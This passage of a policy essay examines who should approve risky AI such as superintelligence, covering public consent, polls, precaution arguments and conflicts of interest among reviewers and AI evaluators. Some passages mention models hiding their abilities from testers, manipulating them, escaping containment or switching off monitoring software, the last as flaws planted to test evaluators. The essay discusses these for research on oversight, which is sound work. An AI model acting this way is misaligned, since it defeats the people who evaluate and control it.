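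Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. He sees neither condition met anywhere today. He would want this consent even for a superintelligence that worked as intended, because it would transform work and most of the rest of society. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the taxi analogy, where the driver needs every passenger's permission, because an elected government could accept the risk on behalf of people who voted against it. Experts would also keep a large role, since voters would need someone to inform them.

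### A car heading for a cliff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Critics sometimes accuse them of setting a standard that no technology could meet. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they reply that they are not asking for proof that AI is safe and doubt that such a proof is possible. A proof can only cover an idealised machine, and real hardware can behave differently. In the "rowhammer" attack, for example, a program changes two areas of computer memory so rapidly that electrical interference alters the area between them, which should be impossible according to the circuit diagram.

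They also approve of society taking justified risks. They claim that superintelligence would kill everyone by default if built with anything like present knowledge. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody needs to discuss whether the seatbelts work.

If they are right, it hardly matters who decides, because any competent panel would refuse permission. Their case therefore depends on a very high estimate of the danger, which many specialists dispute. The consent argument doesn't need a high estimate, because someone who believed the company's figure of 1 in 100,000 for Marlin could still object that nobody had asked the other 8 billion people.

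### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute published its statement alongside a poll. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that it surveyed 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", in which they read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such AI could emerge within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts.

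In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI, asked voters to choose between policies. It describes the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and gives the exact questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). In September the firm Public First surveyed six Western countries for Politico, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
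|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI develop? | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or faster |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them"? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
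| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or compulsory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue for the benefits? | 45% to 51% pause, 31% to 40% continue |

The ban in the American poll is close to what the statement asks for. It would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. Support for it was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. The guardrails option was worded favorably, since it required models to include measures that stop AI from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence. A voter who doubted the guardrails would work might well have preferred the ban.

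Campaigners have overstated what some of the figures show. The institute's press release describes the 64% as people who want scientific agreement on safety first, but that includes the 30% of the sample who thought superhuman AI should never exist. Only about 34% gave the conditional answer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who would leave development to normal business.

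One result of the same poll is awkward for the view that experts should not decide. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that respondents asked who should determine the course of advanced AI chose international scientific organisations most often, with national government agencies a close second. About half favoured scientific organisations of some kind, so many of the people whose consent the campaigners want would apparently hand the decision to experts.

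Later polls also found that Americans are wary of AI. In a September 2026 survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a poll, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

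These opinions may not be firm. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument (2026), 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who had thought hard about a likely extinction would presumably rank AI higher. The polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution than they are getting, but the people polled fall well short of the informed electorate Häggström has in mind.

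### Who would declare the conditions met

Both of the statement's conditions are hard to measure. It doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or which fields they should come from. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, raised a related problem in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* in 2023. She warned that a proposed international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, might find only a "brittle consensus" because research on AI safety was still so thin. A small group of dissenters could also keep the ban in place for ever if the consensus had to include them.

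It is unclear which public's support should count, since support measured in six Western countries leaves out most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. It is also unclear how much support counts as strong, because if 64% does, 51% might too.

Supporters of the statement answer that people can make a moral demand before settling the details. Tegmark pointed out that people called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and one of the statement's most prominent critics, replied that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. He is right, because inspectors can count the children in a factory, but there is no comparable way to measure how close a research project is to superintelligence.

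Another reply is that elected governments already accept risks for their citizens. They license nuclear reactors, and some keep nuclear weapons, without holding a referendum on each decision. Voters who dislike the result can remove the government at the next election. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI needs a special public vote, but it works less well for a global catastrophe, because no election would follow one and no government represents everyone at risk. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, elect the government with the most power over the leading AI developers. Fortune reports that they also have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

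Both conditions can be made specific, though. A legislature could ask several national academies of science whether the evidence for safety was good enough, then vote on whether to proceed. Other countries could join by treaty. This would be much like the proposed rule with a vote added at the end, so the consent argument seems to call for adding to expert review rather than replacing it.

### The risk of crossing the street

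Opponents of prior review say that almost anything has a conceivable chance of causing a catastrophe, and Häggström agrees. He writes that whenever he crosses a street, he might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. If "conceivable" is read strictly, even crossing a street would require a review. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street leads to a global catastrophe is higher than 1 in 10³⁰, and he would not mind if GPT-5 carried a risk of that size.

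Omaar's example is the Large Hadron Collider. It created no dangerous black hole, and she says it would have been misguided to halt physics research because a researcher might one day cause a disaster. She complains that experts "indulged the fantasy", and gives papers by Francesco Calogero and Steven Giddings as examples. But physicists were able to dismiss the fear because they took it seriously. Giddings went on to help produce the white-dwarf argument, which is the best evidence that the collider was safe.

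She also accepts that policymakers should not ignore the danger from AI. She suggests an institute that would watch for AGI, much as astronomers listen for signals from aliens, and alert the world if anyone built it. That alert would come after AGI was built, whereas the proposed rule would require a review before building it.

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to the street-crossing objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Some institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. The burden of proof shifts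 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the danger of extinction bear most of that burden, and he criticises *Nature* for a 2023 editorial that dismissed such concerns as fearmongering without trying to meet it.

Philosophers call the obvious objection "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price thinks the objection is reasonable and would rely on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones. But he says it has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities experts claim are "very far from tiny". Häggström quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023. Other specialists think such numbers are far too high. Even if they were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be at least 1 in 10,000.

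This reply works for superintelligence, which is what the large figures mostly concern. It doesn't justify the word "conceivable", because no expert claims anything similar for an ordinary chatbot or a program that sorts post. Price's principle also concerns which risks deserve attention, and a risk can deserve attention without being a reason to stop. A low bar for starting a review does little harm if most reviews are quick and end in approval, but much more if the builder has to prove that a system is safe and nobody knows how, since nearly every review would then end in refusal.

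Price is less clear about how low the risk should be. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, that limit allows 800 expected deaths. He also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, although the engineers thought the true risk was about 1 in 100. With seven people aboard, the managers' target comes to 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths that low for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, its probability would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion. By Price's own principle, the aviation figure looks far too lenient.

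### Learning from mistakes

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument against demanding safety in advance. He thought people mostly discover what is dangerous by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. If they must guarantee that something will do no harm before they try it, they avoid the mistakes but never gain the knowledge. He also argued that new technology makes societies richer, and that richer societies cope better with unforeseen dangers.

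Ball's objection to the 2025 statement is partly of this kind. He said he would have kept quiet if it had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban after a demonstration of safety, because he couldn't see how the necessary research could go on while the ban was in place. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement and assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

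OpenAI's model for very long tasks failed in ways that led to better tests, which supports Wildavsky. Häggström draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of evidence. He points out that people kept finding new abilities in models for months after release, so no finite set of tests can show that a model is safe. A model might also hide its abilities from the testers, or be persuasive enough to manipulate them. Both sides agree that testing before release misses things, but they disagree about whether the world could recover from what it misses.

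Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to bounce back, to trying to foresee every danger, but his method depends on recovery, which is impossible after extinction. As Price says, people facing a new kind of catastrophe don't have the luxury of trial and error. That is a reason to treat trials that could do irreversible harm separately from the rest. Researchers could keep experimenting with smaller models in contained settings and need a review only before a step where one mistake could be permanent. Ball's worry would then apply only to the last few steps. The breaches at OpenAI show that containment can fail, although the company survived those mistakes and learned from them.

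### The cost of delay

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, under Obama, made a different argument against precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that a strong rule against taking risks is incoherent, because every option carries risks. Holding back a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but other patients die for lack of it, so the rule would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

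Marlin shows how much delay can matter. Suppose the million lives it might save would be saved evenly over ten years. A one-year review would then lead to about 100,000 additional deaths, more than the 80,000 expected deaths on the company's estimate of the risk. On the universities' estimate of 8 million, a year's delay is well worth it if it removes even a small part of the danger. Reviewers who looked only at the harm Marlin might do would never make this comparison. The proposed rule allows for it, since its test is whether the risk is worth taking, but a ban that lasts until safety is proven does not.

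Sunstein made an exception, which his admirers sometimes leave out, for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under his "anti-catastrophe principle", governments would pay particular attention to avoiding the worst outcome, but would still have to consider the costs of the precautions and any new dangers they created. AI that might escape human control is a fairly natural candidate for this exception, so his work supports a careful form of prior review at least as well as it supports the critics.

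### Who benefits from a licence

Economists have long suspected that established companies like licensing because it keeps out competitors. A company with thousands of staff can spare a team to prepare for a review, while a new one may run out of money waiting. The established company can also influence the standards that the reviewers apply. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation. He had his own interest, because Meta gave away its models for others to build on and strict licensing could have made that impossible.

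Other critics have accused the same companies of the reverse. Price quotes *Nature*'s suggestion that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The two accusations partly conflict, but a company could use the same warning to impress investors and to frighten legislators into restricting its rivals.

The objection is serious if the rule covers a large part of the industry, but much weaker at the frontier, where the cost of computing power already keeps out all but a few companies. If only the most capable systems needed a review, a small company could copy what was already on the market without approval. Reviewers with no stake in the industry would also be harder for the incumbents to capture than a company's own auditors.

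Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, went further and described the 2025 statement as a letter to stop AI altogether. Like Ball, he feared that enforcing it would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Supporters replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating such a body. Krishnan also doubted that superintelligence was coming soon. This weakens his complaint, because a ban on building it would interfere with very little for years if it is a long way off.

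### A narrower trigger

A trigger based on the word "conceivable" cannot withstand these objections, but a more precise one might. A developer could need a review before training a system if (1) independent specialists had described a specific way it could cause a global catastrophe, (2) it would probably have the abilities this required, at a level no widely used system had reached, and (3) nobody could show that the probability of the catastrophe was below a threshold set in advance.

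Crossing a street, sorting post and building a model that merely caught up with its competitors would then need no review, and exempting such models answers most of the worry about incumbents. Small experiments could continue, and reviewers would weigh the harm from delay in their verdict. But Marlin would need a review, because researchers had published a scenario, the model would have new skills with pathogens, and nobody had refuted the danger. Any serious attempt at superintelligence would need one too. The floor could be very low, as Price's principle requires, because exceeding it would lead to a review and not automatically to a ban.

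Developers would have an incentive to understate what a planned model could do, so the specialists would need to see its design and its predecessors' test results. The wording would also not cover dangers that nobody had thought of. Even Calogero, who distrusted the reviews of Brookhaven's collider, did not consider that extra dimensions might let a collider make black holes. For AI, it would be sensible to also review any training run much larger than all earlier ones, even if nobody had described how it could go wrong.

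## Who counts as disinterested

Reviewers count as disinterested if they have no stake in the decision beyond those most people share. A stake shared with the whole public doesn't pull their verdict away from what the public would want. If shared stakes disqualified people, nobody could review Marlin, the hypothetical drug-discovery model, because every candidate would die if it destroyed the world, and some might need its drugs.

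Someone who builds AI can sincerely accept a risk to their own life and still accept more risk than the public would, because the builder also gets the discovery, the salary or the shares. Defenders of CERN's collider, the LHC, sometimes missed the same point about physicists. Johnson reports that they would ask how physicists who love their children could possibly endanger the planet. A story in his later article on government agencies is a good answer. Mike Mullane, an astronaut on the space shuttle *Atlantis*, sat nearest the escape hatch and was supposed to open it if the crew had to bail out. He instead spent the re-entry on the upper deck enjoying the view, until the deceleration pinned him to the floor. He thought the view was worth a slightly higher chance of dying, but the rest of the crew faced the higher chance too.

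### Money, careers, loyalty and public commitments

Suppose a regulator is choosing a panel to review Marlin. The candidates in the table are invented. All are well qualified, but each has a reason to favor one outcome.

| Kind of stake | Leans towards approval | Leans towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An engineer who still owns shares in the company | A professor whose grant comes from a donor worried about AI |
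| Career | A tester who hopes to work for the company next | An analyst at an institute that exists to study AI disasters |
| Loyalty | A former colleague of Marlin's designers | A friend of the researchers who published the pathogen scenario |
| Public commitment | A scientist who has called the danger a fantasy | An author whose book predicts human extinction |

The two university groups that put Marlin's risk at 1 in 1,000 could still be full of people from the right-hand column, even though they looked independent because nobody in them worked for the company.

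Members of expert panels can have financial ties to a product's maker or to its competitors. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* examined 476 votes by members of a committee that advises the US medicines regulator, the FDA, on drugs for the digestive system. In 74 of those votes, the member had a financial conflict of interest, 33 involving the drug's sponsor and 41 involving a competitor.

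People can have a career interest in a conclusion even when no company is involved. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critical account of how one medical society wrote its treatment advice, notes that panel members who cite their own research can improve their chances of future funding. It also quotes a Tufts University report saying that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory tend to resist the idea that their whole field has found nothing. People who have spent twenty years warning about AI would presumably find it as hard to accept that they were wrong as those who have spent that time building it.

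To show the influence of loyalty, Johnson cites Samuel Goudsmit, who chaired Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s. Goudsmit wrote in 1957 that he felt he had to keep people off the laboratory's accelerator if their temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good they were at physics. Johnson infers that a Brookhaven physicist who gave any credence to a disaster scenario could expect severe damage to their career. A remark about teamwork made four decades before the strangelet scare is weak support for that inference. Pressure to conform also protects alarming views when they are the accepted ones. Johnson mentions a sociologist who doubted the accepted wisdom about mad cow disease and complained of being made "to feel like a pedophile".

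Public commitments are the hardest stake to handle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would find it awkward to approve a superintelligence. On the other side, the physicist Don Lincoln declared in a book about the LHC that the collider posed "precisely zero risk", though he admitted in the same book that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales. But a firm opinion may just mean that someone has studied the evidence, and excluding everyone with a published view would leave a panel of people who had never worked on the question.

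### Questions for a judge who cannot follow the science

Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* for a judge who has to rule on a danger without being able to follow the physics. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American judges screen scientific testimony by considering, among other things, whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson finds these questions nearly useless for the LHC, because the decisive test could cause the very disaster in dispute, and acceptance by particle physicists means little if they as a group want the machine to run.

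He would have the judge examine how the scientists behaved. The underlying theory may be wrong, someone may have made a mistake in applying it, the group may have fooled itself, or self-interest may have shaped the result. A judge can investigate the last two without knowing physics, by demanding documents and questioning people under oath.

To detect self-interest, the judge would ask who appointed the reviewers, who employs them, and whether anyone would tolerate the arrangement in another industry. Johnson imagines a company that puts a drug on the market because five of its employees call it safe, relying on research by a sixth employee and a scientist about to take a visiting post there. He writes that this would be "a scandal of epic proportions" in the drug industry. CERN's 2008 review was much like this, although outside physicists then checked it.

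The judge would also ask what an insider could expect from speaking up. Johnson considers this question for a physicist with private doubts.

| What the doubter does | If the machine is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet or supports it | Shares in a triumph | Feels embarrassed, briefly |
| Objects and fails to stop it | Becomes a laughing stock | Enjoys being right, briefly |
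| Objects and stops it | Takes the blame for ruining the experiment | Takes the same blame, because nobody ever finds out |

Supporting the machine is the way to get the only attractive outcome. An AI engineer with doubts would face similar choices, and might also have valuable shares to lose. A researcher whose donors fear AI has quite different prospects. If that researcher's warning stops a project, the donors will be pleased, and nobody can ever prove the warning wrong.

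Self-deception is harder to establish. Johnson borrows the idea of groupthink from the psychologist Irving Janis, who thought clever people make foolish decisions together when the group is close-knit, its leaders already prefer one answer, and outsiders have little influence. Johnson thinks CERN meets all three conditions. He also describes a talk at CERN where the physicist John Ellis asked whether anyone in the audience believed tiny black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a warning to dissenters, though he concedes that Ellis was laughing. Sworn testimony from someone who had kept quiet would be much better evidence, and Johnson wants courts to be able to collect it.

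CERN does badly on these questions, but Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC, and says he doesn't lose sleep over the black holes. A judge can use his method to decide how far to trust a reassurance, but not whether it is true. A judge who found the physicists biased would know no more about black holes, but would have a good reason to order a better review.

Asking which answer a witness's employer would prefer is a method for judging insiders who offer reassurance. In AI, some insiders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, warn of danger instead. Critics disagree about how such warnings serve the companies, so a judge may not be able to tell which answer the employer would prefer.

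### Certainty and excitement among physicists

Johnson's 2016 article offers some history on whether scientists are objective about danger. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a uranium nucleus might split. Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist, dismissed the idea. Robert Oppenheimer later argued on several theoretical grounds that fission was impossible, and changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. Leo Szilard, who first proposed the nuclear chain reaction, recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it was to assume one would happen and prepare for it.

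Johnson reads this as a habit of seeing nature in whatever way makes nuclear physics seem safe. The evidence better supports a simpler explanation, overconfidence, since nobody's job in 1934 depended on uranium being unable to split. The episode does count against relying on a field's consensus, and Szilard was right even though he was obviously attached to his own idea.

The stories of how the Manhattan Project's scientists treated their own safety at Trinity, the first atomic test, are more telling. Robert Serber looked straight at the explosion without eye protection. George Kistiakowsky left his concrete shelter and stood on a mound of earth five miles away, because he expected a blast of about 1 kiloton. The actual yield was 18.6 kilotons. Neither man stood to gain money by taking these risks. They were excited, and forms for declaring interests don't cover excitement.

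Johnson concludes that generalist judges may handle such risks better than agency scientists, because courts have time, independence and opposing lawyers. He argues well that expertise doesn't remove bias. He cites research in which experts' disagreements about risk follow their politics, their gender and the kind of institution they work for. He also cites a legal scholar, David Dana, who finds experts more prone than other people to overconfidence. But if these biases are part of human psychology, judges have them too, and Johnson himself says that people without relevant experience tend to dismiss unlikely disasters.

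### The auditors of Gujarat

The history shows why independence might matter, but the best evidence on whether it changes what reviewers report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

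The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licences for false reports, but nobody trusted the results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, which for most of them was less than an honest audit would cost, so auditors were probably leaving out some of the measurements.

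*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A randomly chosen half moved to a new system, in which the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the work and left a modest profit. Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

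Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system cut false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

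Duflo and colleagues tested the new system only as a package, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from the spot checks. They found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The result also depended on technicians being able to measure the same chimney again, and no instrument can measure the chance that Marlin kills everyone.

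### Sponsored studies in medicine

The evidence from medicine covers far more cases but comes from weaker study designs. In 2017, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found this, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference either way.

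The sponsored studies generally did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Someone who inspected only the methods would therefore have missed the bias. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did, which suggests that some of the bias enters when people interpret the results.

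That is a bad sign for judgements about whether a risk is worth taking, which involve a lot of interpretation. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of whether cholesterol-lowering drugs are worth their price. Every study that a drug company sponsored came out in favour of the drug.

More recent work has similar findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

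These comparisons are observational, so sponsored results could look better without any bias, because companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Company money also does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without industry money reported larger benefits. Companies may want accurate results from animals before they spend heavily on human trials. Even in that paper, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

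Committees that write medical guidelines are closer to prior review than any single trial is, because they weigh other people's evidence and make a recommendation. The evidence of bias is weaker for these committees. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favour a treatment as those without, but the plausible range ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect.

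Effects of this size could not explain much of the gap between Marlin's two estimates, which differ by a factor of 100. But medical researchers can count patients, which limits how much a stake in the result can bias their findings. A stake may bias estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe more, because the evidence is so scarce.

### Who pays the evaluators of AI systems

The people who know most about frontier AI mostly work on it for a living. Industry professionals have "unparalleled information" on what AI can do and what its risks are, according to a 2025 proposal from Oxford that would still keep company staff off the main committee of a UN panel. Expert review therefore needs some way to draw on their knowledge.

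Outside organisations that test AI models are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many of them as small and at risk of depending on fees from the companies they assess. Some of their technical staff may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the case of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

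OpenAI chose all four of its embedded evaluators, and its agreements with them have some of these weaknesses. A judge using Johnson's list of questions would also ask why OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who later criticised the terms.

Charitable donations have filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie call them unpredictable and insufficient. Donations also leave evaluators with a stake in what they find, because donors who give out of fear of AI may lose interest in an evaluator that never finds anything frightening. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so he would have to declare his own commitment.

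The two men propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. The fund copies Gujarat's central payment and stops companies from choosing their own assessors. However, Gujarat already had a form of rotation when its auditors were misreporting nearly a third of their readings, and the proposal leaves out Gujarat's surprise checks and pay for accuracy.

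The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra is the closest thing so far to a surprise check, and its results were less favorable than OpenAI's own. The tests differed, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI skewed its result, but nobody would have known about the gap without a tester that OpenAI did not employ.

### Rules on paper

Bodies that take conflicts of interest seriously have quite different rules about them. In March 2025, negotiators at the United Nations circulated a first draft of the terms for an international scientific panel on AI, which would assess AI's risks and benefits but not approve or block any system. The draft would require the panel's experts to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

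In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose a committee of 15 to 20 experts that would exclude anyone who currently works for a company or a government, or who earns significant consulting fees from one. Separate working groups would study particular topics, and each could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society.

| Body | Rule | Who can still take part |
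|---|---|---|
| UN panel, draft of March 2025 | Experts declare their interests | Company staff who declare theirs |
| Expert committee proposed by Morse and colleagues | No current job with, or significant income from, industry or government | Former employees |
| Working groups proposed by Morse and colleagues | At most 3 of 15 to 20 members with ties to industry or civil society | A minority with current ties |
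| FDA advisory committees, in 2006 | The agency may waive a conflict | Members it needs badly enough |

The cap in the working groups is a sensible compromise, because three insiders can explain how a model works without outvoting everyone else. It also makes sense to count civil society towards the cap, since campaigners have stakes too. But Morse and colleagues would let a council of 40 governments rewrite the final report by a two-thirds vote, and they want the leading AI countries on that council. Governments could therefore change a report that their civil servants were barred from drafting as members of the expert committee. Morse and colleagues accept this because they hope governments will take more notice of a report they have approved.

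Written rules also fail if nobody enforces them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 medical organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to companies. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts for 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 guidelines, but only one of those guidelines had disclosed any.

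Adding members of the public to a review panel does not guarantee its independence. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom come from groups that drug companies help to fund (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). The agency has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest than to the scientists'.

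### Whether outsiders know enough

People who defend insiders say that anyone with no stake in frontier AI knows too little to judge it. The FDA has long accepted a version of this argument. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the agency could grant a waiver letting an adviser with a conflict of interest take part if its need for the person's services outweighed the conflict. In the study of the digestive drugs committee, every member with a conflict had such a waiver.

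The same study suggests the committee needed members with conflicts less than it seemed to. Their share of its votes fell from about a third in the ten years to 2005 to about a tenth or less after that, and the committee continued its work. Members with conflicts may be harder to replace in AI, though, because far fewer people have trained a frontier model than specialize in medicine.

Arthur Compton took the insiders' argument to an extreme. In 1942 his team was preparing to start the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. He knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster, but decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, who was a lawyer. Compton later explained that Hutchins, with the university's welfare in mind, could only have said no, "and this answer would have been wrong".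 The reactor ran safely. But by that explanation, Compton excluded Hutchins as much for his interests as for his ignorance. Hutchins had reason to favor caution on behalf of the people an accident would have hurt.

The Gujarat case suggests an answer to the objection. Auditors there became more truthful when they no longer depended on the factory for the job and the fee, though they knew as much about pollution as before. This is a reason to hire AI reviewers with inside experience and change whom they answer to. A pooled fund could require former employees to sell their shares first, then pay them well enough that they didn't need a developer's business. It would do little about their friendships with former colleagues or their hopes of returning to the company.

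Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had many auditors doing the same routine job, but OpenAI's four evaluators have different specialities. Picking one at random could send an expert on model internals to judge security. Random assignment would work better for narrower tasks, such as repeating a standard set of tests.

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and lets every expert take part, but readers still have to guess how much to discount a conflicted opinion. Recusal, in which members with a direct conflict stand aside, is stricter, but for the most advanced models it might exclude the only people who understand them, unless they can still give evidence. Courts already allow witnesses, but not jurors, to have an interest in the outcome. Morse and colleagues would do something similar by giving companies an advisory council that comments on drafts, while independent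 experts write the report.

The two opposed teams associated with Calogero can use people who know the system well, because their members don't have to be neutral, but someone competent must choose between the teams. Johnson quotes an 1872 law journal, which said that when each side summons its own experts, the collision "ends only in utter darkness". Specialists from neighbouring fields might be able to choose. A statistician can notice that someone has mistaken a bound for an estimate, and a nuclear safety engineer can recognise a rushed analysis, even if neither knows how to train a model. Johnson thinks even a judge could spot haste.

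Physicists have another remedy, which works even when researchers badly want a particular answer. Johnson describes a search for free quarks, particles with a smaller charge than the electron's. The early results fitted the expected charges extremely well. The researchers then redid the calculations with a random number added to the data, which they removed only at the end so that nobody could tell along the way whether the results matched the expected charges. This time the results did not fit. AI evaluators could similarly score records of a model's behaviour without knowing which company made it. This would make it harder to favour a client, though it would not remove bias from their views on AI in general.

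### A test with planted flaws

Much of the dispute is about facts that an experiment could measure but nobody has measured. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's theoretical proposal for checking on a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. An independent body could do this with AI by training flaws into a set of models, such as a habit of hiding dangerous skills or of switching off monitoring software, and then asking evaluators to write safety reports on them. A developer would choose and pay half of the evaluators, picked at random, and a common fund would pay the rest. If the source of the money mattered as much as the whole package did in Gujarat, about 40 planted flaws in each group should usually be enough to show it, provided each flaw was a separate test.

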